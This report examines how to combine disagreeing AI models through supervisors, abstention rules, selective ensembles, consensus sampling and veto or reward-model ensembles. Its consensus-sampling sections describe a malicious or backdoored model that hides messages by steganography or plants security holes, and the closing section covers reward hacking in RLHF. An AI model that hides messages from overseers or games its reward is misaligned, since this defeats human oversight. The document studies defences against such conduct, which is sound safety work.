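The AIA Forecaster uses the mean as a fallback in nearly the sense this report defines. Ten agents, all based on OpenAI's o3 model, search the news independently, and each gives a probability for the same future event. A supervising model looks for disagreements in the agents' reasoning, such as two different figures for how often an event of this kind happens, and runs searches to settle them. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast if the rating is high and the mean otherwise. The full system then extremizes the result, but the scores below are for forecasts before that step.

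In the drug example, the supervisor might read a concern about a particular liver enzyme in the third model's output and look the enzyme up. If it found a clear answer, it would use that instead of 0.633. An inconclusive search would leave the answer at 0.633, no worse than before.

Alur and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 498 forecasts from ForecastBench. They also tried two supervisors that could not search. One reasoned from the ten forecasts to a new probability, and the other had to pick the best of the ten.

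| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches, with the confidence rule | 0.1125 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor that does not search | 0.1168 |
| One forecast at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor that picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |

Both supervisors without new evidence did worse than the plain mean. The one that picked a forecast did no better than a random draw. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models tended to overemphasize outlying opinions.

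The variance identity helps explain why picking one forecast is so hard. The ten forecasts' average score exceeds the score of their mean by their variance, which is about 0.0042 here if the random draw is typical. A supervisor that picks one forecast gives up that gain, so its pick must score 0.0042 better than the forecasts do on average to match the mean. With Christensen's pair, the supervisor has to recognize Right quite reliably before picking does better than averaging the two.

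Schoenegger and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment. They showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and asked each model to revise its own forecast. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's median did better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, and both differences were statistically significant. The models weighted the two forecasts less well than a fixed rule of half each.

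New evidence seems to matter more than the method of combining forecasts. Letting the AIA agents search improved their score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, about twice the gain from averaging ten forecasts and six times the searching supervisor's lead over the mean.

The supervisor's lead of 0.0015 is small. Alur and colleagues give significance tests for their headline comparisons, such as the full system against superforecasters, but no uncertainty intervals for the scores in the table. Two details suggest that the uncertainty is considerable. First, a single forecast scores 0.1182 in their experiment on simple pools and 0.1199 in their experiment on supervisors, although the two scores should measure the same thing. That difference of 0.0017 is larger than the supervisor's lead, though single forecasts do vary more than means of ten. Second, the 498 forecasts are not all independent, because they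 cover only 200 questions, many of which Karger and colleagues asked about at several future dates.

It is also unclear how much search and the confidence rule each contributed to the lead, because Alur and colleagues compared only a supervisor that had both with one that had neither. A supervisor that did not search, but kept the mean unless it was highly confident, might have done about as well as the mean. One that searched and always replaced the mean might have done worse. Testing these two combinations as well would have separated the effects.

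The benchmark average may also be a poor guide to how the mean and the supervisor perform on splits, because most of the benchmark's questions probably weren't serious splits. A variance of 0.0042 corresponds to a typical spread of only six or seven percentage points among the ten agents, while the drug panel's variance of 0.096 is more than twenty times as large. The searching supervisor may well be more useful on serious splits, since wide disagreement gives it more to look up, but a confident mistake would also do more harm. Testing this would require the same scores for the questions on which the agents disagreed most.

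## Giving no answer unless the models agree

A system abstains when it returns no answer or passes the question to a person or another system. In the drug example, the system would tell the patient that the models disagree and that she should ask a pharmacist before taking both drugs.

The case for abstaining is clearest when the patient can ask a pharmacist instead. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a general practitioner who cannot identify an ailment and refers the patient to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but acting on a wrong diagnosis can be catastrophic. Disagreement among the models gives a system an easy way to choose which questions to refer. Voting and averaging produce an answer to every question, and a patient who sees only "yes" or "0.63" cannot tell that one model in three rated the combination dangerous.

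### Suspending judgement

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), the philosopher Richard Feldman argues for abstaining. He imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them could have. She should believe neither accusation until she learns more. Now suppose two equally able detectives share all this evidence, and one concludes that Lefty is guilty while the other concludes that Righty is. Feldman holds that a body of evidence supports at most one of two competing conclusions. Neither detective has a reason to think that she is the one who read the evidence correctly, so both should suspend judgement.

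This resembles the moment when a fallback takes over, since by then the members may have exchanged their reasoning and still disagree.

Defenders of the "steadfast" view reply that disagreement doesn't cancel the evidence. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), argues that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the evidence points to Lefty, the detective who saw this may keep her belief despite her colleague's mistake. Steadfast philosophers also worry that anyone who suspended judgement whenever able people disagree would have few opinions left about politics, history or philosophy.

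Kelly's reply works better for the detective than for a panel, because a fallback uses only the models' conclusions, as with Christensen's Right and Wrong. But the worry about spreading applies fully to panels, since ten independent members that are each right 80% of the time all agree on only 11% of questions.

Feldman's argument is also weaker when the sides are unequal. His two detectives disagree with each other, whereas the drug panel is split two against one. Under Condorcet's conditions, suspending judgement would discard the majority's answer, which is probably correct. Suspending judgement may still be the better choice, depending on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

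### Chow's rule

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics of abstention to a "reject option" that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and silence costs $d$. If the system's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $1 - p$ on average. The system should therefore answer only when

$$p \ge 1 - d.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer. The system then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If the penalty for abstaining is above 0.5, a system with two possible answers should never abstain, because its more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

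The drug panel's mean is 0.633, so under the rule the ensemble should abstain whenever giving no answer is less than 0.367 times as bad as giving a wrong one. Abstaining is probably much less bad than that if the user only has to go to a pharmacist instead.

Chow's rule can also be used to decide when to require unanimity. In a panel of three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time and a 2–1 answer 20% of the time. Answering only when all three agree is therefore the best policy if giving no answer is between 0.015 and 0.2 times as bad as giving a wrong one. Above that range, the system should also accept 2–1 votes, and below it, the system should withhold even unanimous answers.

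The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a wrong "safe" has a loss of 1, a wrong "unsafe" has a loss of 0.1 because the patient merely misses a useful drug, and a referral has a loss of 0.05. If the probability that the drugs are safe is $p$, the expected loss is $1 - p$ for saying "safe" and $0.1p$ for saying "unsafe". The system should say "safe" when $p$ is at least 0.95, say "unsafe" when it is at most 0.5, and refer the patient in between. It should therefore refer the patient when $p$ is 0.633. The loss from giving no answer can also vary between questions, since a referral is more burdensome at three in the morning than at noon. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such variation by writing this loss as a function of the case.

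Finding $p$ is difficult. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the probabilities exactly, which it calls impossible in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96, so it needs to know only whether $p$ is above or below the threshold. Agreement among the ensemble's members is one possible signal of this.

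### The unanimity principle

One agreement rule comes with a proof that it never gives a wrong answer. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) built a system that learns to translate English questions into database queries. Their motivating example is the question "How many painkillers should I take?", where answering "don't know" is better than making a serious mistake.

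Many translation rules may fit the same training examples. The system considers every rule in a chosen family that fits, and answers a new question only if they all give the same output. If the true rule belongs to the family, this answer is correct, because the true rule fits the training examples and is therefore one of the rules that agree. No error-free system that uses the same family could answer more often, because on every other question at least two of the fitting rules disagree and either might be the true one.

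The system can answer questions it has never seen. Given the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first from the second and adding the third. Every rule in the family that fits the three examples must give this same result. The family contains infinitely many rules, but Khani and colleagues prove that comparing just two of them, chosen at random in the right way, detects any disagreement with probability 1.

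On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered 70% of the individual predicates (the parts of a formal query) and 59% of the complete queries. The real questions broke some of the method's assumptions, so the proof did not guarantee that every answer would be correct.

The proof assumes that the true rule is in the family. For a panel of language models, the equivalent assumption is that at least one member is right on every question, which nobody can guarantee. For example, three models can agree on an outdated warning about a drug.

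Avoiding all errors can also require many abstentions when the assumption does hold. Balsubramani describes a learner that keeps a list of hypotheses and answers only if they all agree. When they don't, it abstains, learns the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of a million allows at most 999,999 abstentions. The learner can come close to that limit. Suppose exactly one of a million drug pairs is dangerous, and the list has one hypothesis for each pair it could be. Whenever the learner meets a new pair, one remaining hypothesis predicts "dangerous" and the others predict "safe", so it abstains, possibly until only one pair is left. A learner that always answered "safe" would make only one mistake, but that mistake would be to call the dangerous pair safe.

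If the learner is allowed a few mistakes, it can answer when a large majority of the hypotheses agree. With $N$ hypotheses and $k$ permitted mistakes, Balsubramani reports a limit of $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions. For a million hypotheses, one permitted mistake reduces the limit from 999,999 to 2,000, and two reduce it to 300.

### A statistical test on the vote

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a softer rule. They address the problem that two copies of the same neural network, trained from different random starting values, often give different answers for the same person. On a German credit dataset, 24 such copies were not unanimous on 57% of the test cases. On six other datasets, the share was between 4% and 10%.

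Their selective ensemble trains several copies of a model, counts the votes for the two most common answers and applies a two-sided binomial test. The test calculates the p-value, which is how often a vote at least this lopsided would occur if the two answers were equally likely. The ensemble returns the more common answer if the p-value is at most 0.05 and abstains otherwise.

| Members | Vote | p-value | Output at the 5% level |
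|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 0.25 | Abstain |
| 5 | 5–0 | 0.063 | Abstain |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | Answer |
| 10 | 8–2 | 0.109 | Abstain |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | Answer |

An ensemble of five therefore abstains on every question at this level, as Black and colleagues found, and the three-member drug panel could never answer either. The designer of a small ensemble has to relax the level or draw more samples.

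Ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other on any test case in the seven datasets. When only the random starting values varied, they abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and on 3% to 6% of the cases in the other datasets. Black and colleagues count every abstention as an error when they report accuracy, which makes the method look worse than it is. On the German credit data, they report 57.6% for ten members, but the ensemble was right on about 81% of the cases it answered, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary vote on all cases. This implies that the ordinary vote was right on about 58% of the cases the selective ensemble skipped. By Chow's rule, it is better to skip those cases if an abstention is less than about 0.42 times as bad as an error.

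The guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, the ensemble either abstains or returns the answer that this training procedure most often produces, which may not be the correct one. If the procedure usually produces a wrong answer, a larger ensemble returns that answer more reliably, as also happens when self-consistency backfires. The test also assumes that members are independent draws from a single source, so its p-values have no clear meaning for a panel of three models from three companies.

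### A threshold from labelled data

A designer who has questions with known answers can measure how agreement relates to accuracy and set the threshold accordingly. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, 2026) did this for passages in which a language model quotes the Qur'an or a hadith (a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words or deeds). Models sometimes misquote these texts, and for a believer a confident fabrication is much worse than an admission of ignorance. An existing competition does not allow systems to abstain from labeling any quoted passage.

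Rushdi, Khan and Akengin combined seven sets of model outputs, some public and some from their own runs. They scored each passage by how much the outputs differed from the majority label and gave no answer when the score was too high. To choose the cut-off, they split the labelled data 60/40 for calibration and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate given the errors in a sample.

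Such a bound allows for the possibility that a system did well on the test by luck. A system that makes no errors in 100 labelled answers might still have a true error rate of 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A designer who tries ten thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to get a lucky result, so the bound has to be stricter. Sharing the 5% risk equally among the ten attempts raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 5%. Rushdi and colleagues make an adjustment of this kind.

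The system passed the competition's reference accuracy by abstaining on 14% of the passages in the development set. When it abstained on 44%, 94% of its answers were correct. For every 100 passages, that is about 53 correct labels, 3 wrong ones and 44 that someone else has to check. The competition's test answers are not public, so the comparison with its leaderboard is only a rough guide.

This approach works even if no member is always right and the members' errors are correlated. If all seven sets of outputs share a mistake, the mistake shows up in the calibration data and raises the measured error. The approach does require labelled data, and the bound holds only for new questions that resemble that data, so a threshold that works for scripture may be badly wrong for drug interactions.

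### Consensus sampling for free-form text

The rules so far count identical answers, but two models that each write a paragraph about a drug will almost never use the same words. Comparing meanings doesn't always help, because some dangers are invisible in the text. A program can contain a security hole that no reviewer can find. A model can also use steganography, which means hiding a message in output that looks ordinary.

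*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same text. A language model can calculate how likely it was to write any given text, including one written by another model. If one model writes an answer and a second would have written it with nearly the same probability, the answer is unlikely to contain something that only the first model would include. A text that only one model would plausibly have written is suspect, however good it looks. Kalai and colleagues accept that this discards brilliant answers that only one model would produce, since that model could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that a US standards agency approved when it seemed the most elegant option and that turned out to contain a deliberate back door.

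The algorithm takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the designer assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it write an output $y$.
2. Have all $k$ models calculate their probability of writing $y$, and sort these from lowest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to highest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
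3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)},$$

which is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise discard $y$ and start another round.

If no output survives after $R$ rounds, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose an ensemble has three models, two of which are safe, and there are three possible outputs, A, B and C. The first model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the third assigns 0, 0.1 and 0.9.

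| Output | Chance that a round draws it | Average of the two lowest probabilities | Chance of acceptance once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.367 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.267 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.367 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The chance that a round returns an output is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, which always equals the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. These averages add up to the chance that a round returns anything at all, which Kalai and colleagues call $Z$. Here $Z$ = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. Rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability

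$$(1 - Z)^R.$$

Suppose C is unsafe. A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its output, returns C with probability 0.367. One round of consensus sampling returns C with probability 0.10 and abstains with probability 0.45.

The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. For any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, the chance that a round returns one of them is the sum of the averages of the $s$ lowest probabilities. The safest $s$ models cannot have a lower average on any output, because the lowest probabilities are by definition the lowest. A single round is therefore at most as risky as the safest $s$ models are on average, and $R$ rounds are at most $R$ times as risky:

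$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U),$$

where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th lowest of the models' probabilities of producing something unsafe. Nobody has to define or recognize an unsafe output for this to hold.

More rounds mean fewer abstentions and more risk:

| Rounds | Chance of abstaining | Chance of emitting C | Bound on that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
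| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.165 | 0.30 |

If the algorithm kept going until it returned an answer, it would return C 18% of the time, which is half the mixture's rate but almost double the 10% rate of either safe model. A designer who knew which models were safe would therefore do better to use one of them alone. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

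A factor of $R$ matters little if safe models almost never do the harmful thing. Suppose a safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of planting a security hole in a program. With 29 rounds, the algorithm's risk is at most 29 in a million, no matter how often the third model plants one. By the same reasoning, a single response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits through a hidden message, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds.

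The algorithm is much less suited to ordinary mistakes. In the drug example, where the models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, one round returns "yes" with probability 0.5, returns "no" with probability 0.15 and abstains otherwise. If the algorithm continues until it answers, it returns "yes" 77% of the time, more than the plain mixture's 63%. This is intended if the third model is malicious. But if the third model has correctly detected a danger that the others missed, consensus sampling suppresses the warning, because it has no defence against a mistaken majority. For a similar reason, Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a back door in one model than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, since a single jailbreak often works on many models.

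### Experiments and the problem of overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems. In one, three sources produced strings of 64 bits. Two were safe and nearly random, and the third always hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. When the secret was a single bit, the algorithm suppressed little, because a random string contains the right bit half the time. As the secret grew longer, the safe sources produced it by chance less often, and the algorithm suppressed it more strongly.

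The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its image. The numbers were invisible to the eye, but a decoder recovered all of them from the 150 images that contained them.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
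| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a true rate of up to 12% is compatible with the zeros. The conditions were also ideal. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly about which images were likely. The third source's images were easy to reject because it gave them a probability of 1 and all others 0. $Z$ is therefore 0.5, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the results. Kalai and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a sanity check.

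The method's main weakness is that real models differ from one another. The *overlap* of a set of models is the probability that they jointly place on the same outputs, calculated by adding up the lowest probability that any of them gives each output. The two safe models in the example overlap by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability at most $0.9^R$, which falls below 5% after 29 rounds. If the safe models don't overlap at all, a malicious third model can make the algorithm abstain every time.

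On long texts, overlap can nearly vanish even between models that are equally safe and good. Suppose one model puts a comma before the final "and" in 90% of lists and another in 10%. For a text with one list, their overlap is 0.2. If they choose independently for each list, the overlap falls to 0.002 for a text with ten lists, although no reader would care about the difference. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to stick to the convention it started with, which would slow the decline. But they also report that Vyas and colleagues (2023), whose work on copyright protection inspired the algorithm, measured very little overlap between language models, even those they had trained by the same method.

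Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to create more overlap, such as having large models write short hints that a small, trusted model uses to write the final text. No experiment has tested these suggestions yet. Overlap comes more easily when the answer is short and tightly specified, like a chemical formula or a yes-or-no verdict, but simpler agreement rules already work in those cases. Consensus sampling also needs each model's probabilities for text that other models wrote, and a company that sells only finished answers doesn't supply those probabilities.

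### An attempt to remove abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always returns an answer. It runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the few rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, adds up the highest $k - s$ probabilities that the models gave each one, and returns the output with the largest sum. This is meant to stop a malicious model from blocking a good output by giving it a very low probability.

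Always answering adds a term to the risk bound:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U) + (1-Z)^R \rho(U),$$

where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The proof treats this extra term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks as $R$ grows. That is true if the models overlap well. If $Z$ is 0.01, ten rounds fail 90% of the time, and the final step decides nearly everything. The guarantee is therefore weakest in exactly the situation that made the original algorithm abstain.

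In the example with A, B and C, one round of the variant offers no protection. If the round fails, the only rejected output is the one the system has just drawn, so the system returns it and emits C with probability 0.367, the same as the plain mixture. The probability falls to 0.31 with two rounds and 0.22 with three, compared with 0.145 and 0.165 for the original. The final step favours C because the third model's 0.9 is the highest probability that any model assigns to any output.

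*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that, in experiments where a minority of the models were simulated malicious ones, the "safe rate" rose from 20.4% under the original algorithm to 82.9% under the variant, and abstention fell from 71.8% to zero. The safe rate is the share of responses that came from a safe model, and abstentions seem to count against it. If so, the share of all outputs that came from malicious models rose from 7.8% to 17.1%. When the malicious models colluded, it rose from 15.6% to 32.1%.

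The original method abstains because a harmful output is worse than none, and by that standard the variant roughly doubles the harm. Someone who values answers may still prefer the variant because, without collusion, it responded far more often and safe models supplied 83% of its responses, compared with 72% of the original's. Neither percentage measures harm directly, since a malicious model can produce harmless text and a safe model can make a mistake.

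### Uneven coverage

Jones and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that when a classifier abstains on cases it is unsure about, its average accuracy can rise while the accuracy gap between groups widens. They call this an "insidious failure mode" because the system appears to work well unless someone checks each group separately.

Agreement rules can have the same effect. Suppose a panel of three independent models is given questions with two possible answers. Of these questions, 90% are in English, where each model is right 90% of the time. The other 10% are in a language the models handle badly, where each is right 40% of the time.

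| | English | Other language | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 97.2% | 35.2% | 91.0% |
| Coverage if all three must agree | 73.0% | 28.0% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 22.9% | 96.7% |

Requiring unanimity raises overall accuracy from 91.0% to 96.7%. But speakers of the other language get an answer only 28% of the time, and the answers they get are worse than before, because when models that are usually wrong agree, they most likely agree on a wrong answer.

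Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before it starts to abstain. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the training method they used to make accuracy more equal, which optimizes for the groups on which a model does worst.

Later research has looked more closely at coverage itself, which Jones and colleagues left for future work. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a confidence threshold gives all groups the same coverage at every setting only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Without that independence, two groups can still have equal coverage at one threshold, but changing the threshold may make their coverage unequal. Groups with equal coverage can also differ in accuracy.

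A designer could instead cap the error rate for each group, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does. This protects speakers of the other language from bad answers by giving them fewer answers. According to the paper, a group with a structurally higher error rate will always receive fewer answers under the same cap. In the table above, even the unanimous answers for those speakers are wrong 77% of the time, so a 10% cap would leave them with no answers.

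*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applied one fixed confidence threshold to the same items in 51 language versions on three production systems, and coverage differed between languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language can even out the coverage, but a lower threshold lets through answers the model is less confident in. Translating the questions before giving them to the model also narrowed the gaps. This is closer to the remedy Jones and colleagues recommend, since a good translation can improve the model's answers as well as make them more frequent.

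## Adopting the answer of the most cautious model

A panel that follows its most cautious member acts on the estimate of 0.2 and tells the patient not to take the two drugs together. A *worst-case rule* acts on the least favourable estimate, no matter how many members disagree. A *veto rule* imposes the cautious answer once a set minority of members, such as four out of fourteen, call for it.

Letting one member overrule two is often bad statistics, but it makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. With the two drugs, for example, many unnecessary warnings are worth accepting to prevent one death. Letting one member overrule the others also makes sense when all the members lean toward approval. Because they rarely object, an objection is stronger evidence than an approval, and a few objections can outweigh many approvals.

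### How many warnings to require

Suppose three independent detectors check whether pairs of drugs are dangerous. Each misses 5% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If one flag is enough to block a pair, a dangerous pair gets through only when all three detectors miss it, with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A safe pair gets through only when none of them flags it, with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the system wrongly blocks 14.3% of safe pairs.

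If blocking takes two flags, a dangerous pair gets through when two or three detectors miss it:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725.$$

The false-alarm rate is also 0.725%, because each detector makes both kinds of error equally often. If blocking requires all three flags, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the reverse of those when one flag is enough.

| Flags needed to block | Dangerous pairs missed | False alarms on safe pairs |
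|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Requiring one flag instead of two divides the misses by 58 and multiplies the false alarms by about 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous pairs are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Among safe pairs, 13.5% get a flag from exactly one of these detectors, compared with only 0.7% of dangerous pairs, because a real danger nearly always sets off at least two. A lone flag therefore does not mean that the pair is probably dangerous. A system that blocks on a lone flag does so because missing a real danger would be terrible, and its "unsafe" label is not an estimate of probability.

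The result is different when detectors lean toward approval. Suppose each one flags only 25% of dangerous pairs and 4% of safe ones. Then 42% of dangerous pairs and 11% of safe ones get exactly one flag. A lone flag therefore nearly quadruples the odds of danger, but a majority vote would still approve the pair. Majority voting catches just 16% of dangerous pairs with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while the one-flag rule catches 58% with a false-alarm rate of 11.5%.

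The number of flags required also has to grow with the panel. Ten detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will together flag 40% of safe pairs at least once. With fourteen such detectors and a rule that requires four flags, false alarms fall to 0.4% and misses nearly disappear, as long as the detectors are independent.

### A minority veto for lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a veto of this kind on language models that judge other models' work. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged the feedback of all fourteen as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

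Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a lean toward approval that Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness bias". The bias is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right more than 92% of the time. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

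The purpose of the panel was to estimate each model's precision, meaning the share of its feedback that is valid. The "maximum error" is the largest gap between the panel's estimate and the human experts' figure for any of the six models. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues compared a majority rule, which accepts feedback that gets at least eight approvals, with a veto rule, which rejects feedback that gets at least four objections:

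| Rule | Maximum error with 9.7% of votes missing | Maximum error with 3.5% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Four objections | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

Votes were missing because judges often broke the required output format, and some simple repairs recovered most of them. The gaps hurt the majority rule because a missing vote has the same effect as an objection. Under the veto, a missing vote has the same effect as an approval, which is usually the right guess when over 92% of the feedback is valid. In the drug example, that guess would be dangerous because a model that crashed would count as having no objection. A designer who copies the veto should decide separately how to treat missing votes.

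A threshold of four is about what one would expect from the judges' error rates. If fourteen independent judges each flagged 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones, an item with three objections would be slightly more likely to be invalid than valid, and one with four would be about 91% likely to be invalid. But Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose the threshold, so the 2.8 points probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Choosing a threshold for a new task would require labelled data from that task.

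The result is also weaker evidence about individual answers than it seems. The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and it accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would wrongly accept about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. These mistakes nearly cancel in the estimate of precision, which comes out at 93.5% instead of 92.5%, but each one still affects a student. In total, the veto makes about 94 mistakes, while approving everything would make 75. The veto is still the better rule if accepting bad feedback does much more harm than rejecting good feedback, but the 2.8 points don't measure that difference in harm.

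No threshold can catch a problem that every judge misses. The fourteen judges unanimously approved about 26% of the invalid feedback. If they were independent and each caught 25% of it, they would all miss the same item only 2% of the time, so these judges often miss the same problems.

Jain and colleagues found a method that estimates precision better than any vote. For example, if a judge approves 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and it approves 94.5% of a new model's feedback, the precision $g$ satisfies $0.945 = 0.96g + 0.75(1-g)$, which gives 92.9%. They fitted such equations to all the judges at once. With human labels for five of the models, the maximum error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The method corrects a known bias instead of compensating for it with a strict rule, but it gives only an overall rate and doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are bad.

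### Reward models in training

Developers also use cautious rules when training a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model learns to produce answers that get high scores from a *reward model*, which is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model also learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and after a while the scores can keep rising while the real quality falls, a problem called *overoptimization* or reward hacking.

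If several reward models score each answer, an answer that fools only some of them produces a split. A rule then has to turn the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

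The first is the mean, the second is the minimum, and the third subtracts a penalty from the mean that grows with the variance of the scores. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 9, 8 and 2 and answer B scores of 6, 6 and 5:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | B |
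| Mean minus half the variance | 1.56 | 5.56 | B |

The mean selects answer A even though one member scores it very low, while the other two rules select the answer that all three members score reasonably well. The variance penalty can give an answer a lower score than any member does, as it does for A. With a penalty below about 0.07 instead of 0.5, that rule would also select A.

Taking the minimum makes sense only if the members score on the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same question. One model could score every answer three points lower than the others while agreeing with them about how the answers compare, and the minimum would always be that model's score. They changed the training to keep the scores close to a common zero.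 Panels of language-model judges have the same problem, since the minimum would often be the mark of the strictest grader, such as Gemini in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*.

Early results favoured the cautious rules. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models that differed only in random seed, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In one version they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. In one test a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the system kept the one with the highest combined score. With the noisy labels, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Taking the mean score still led to overoptimization in that setting, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

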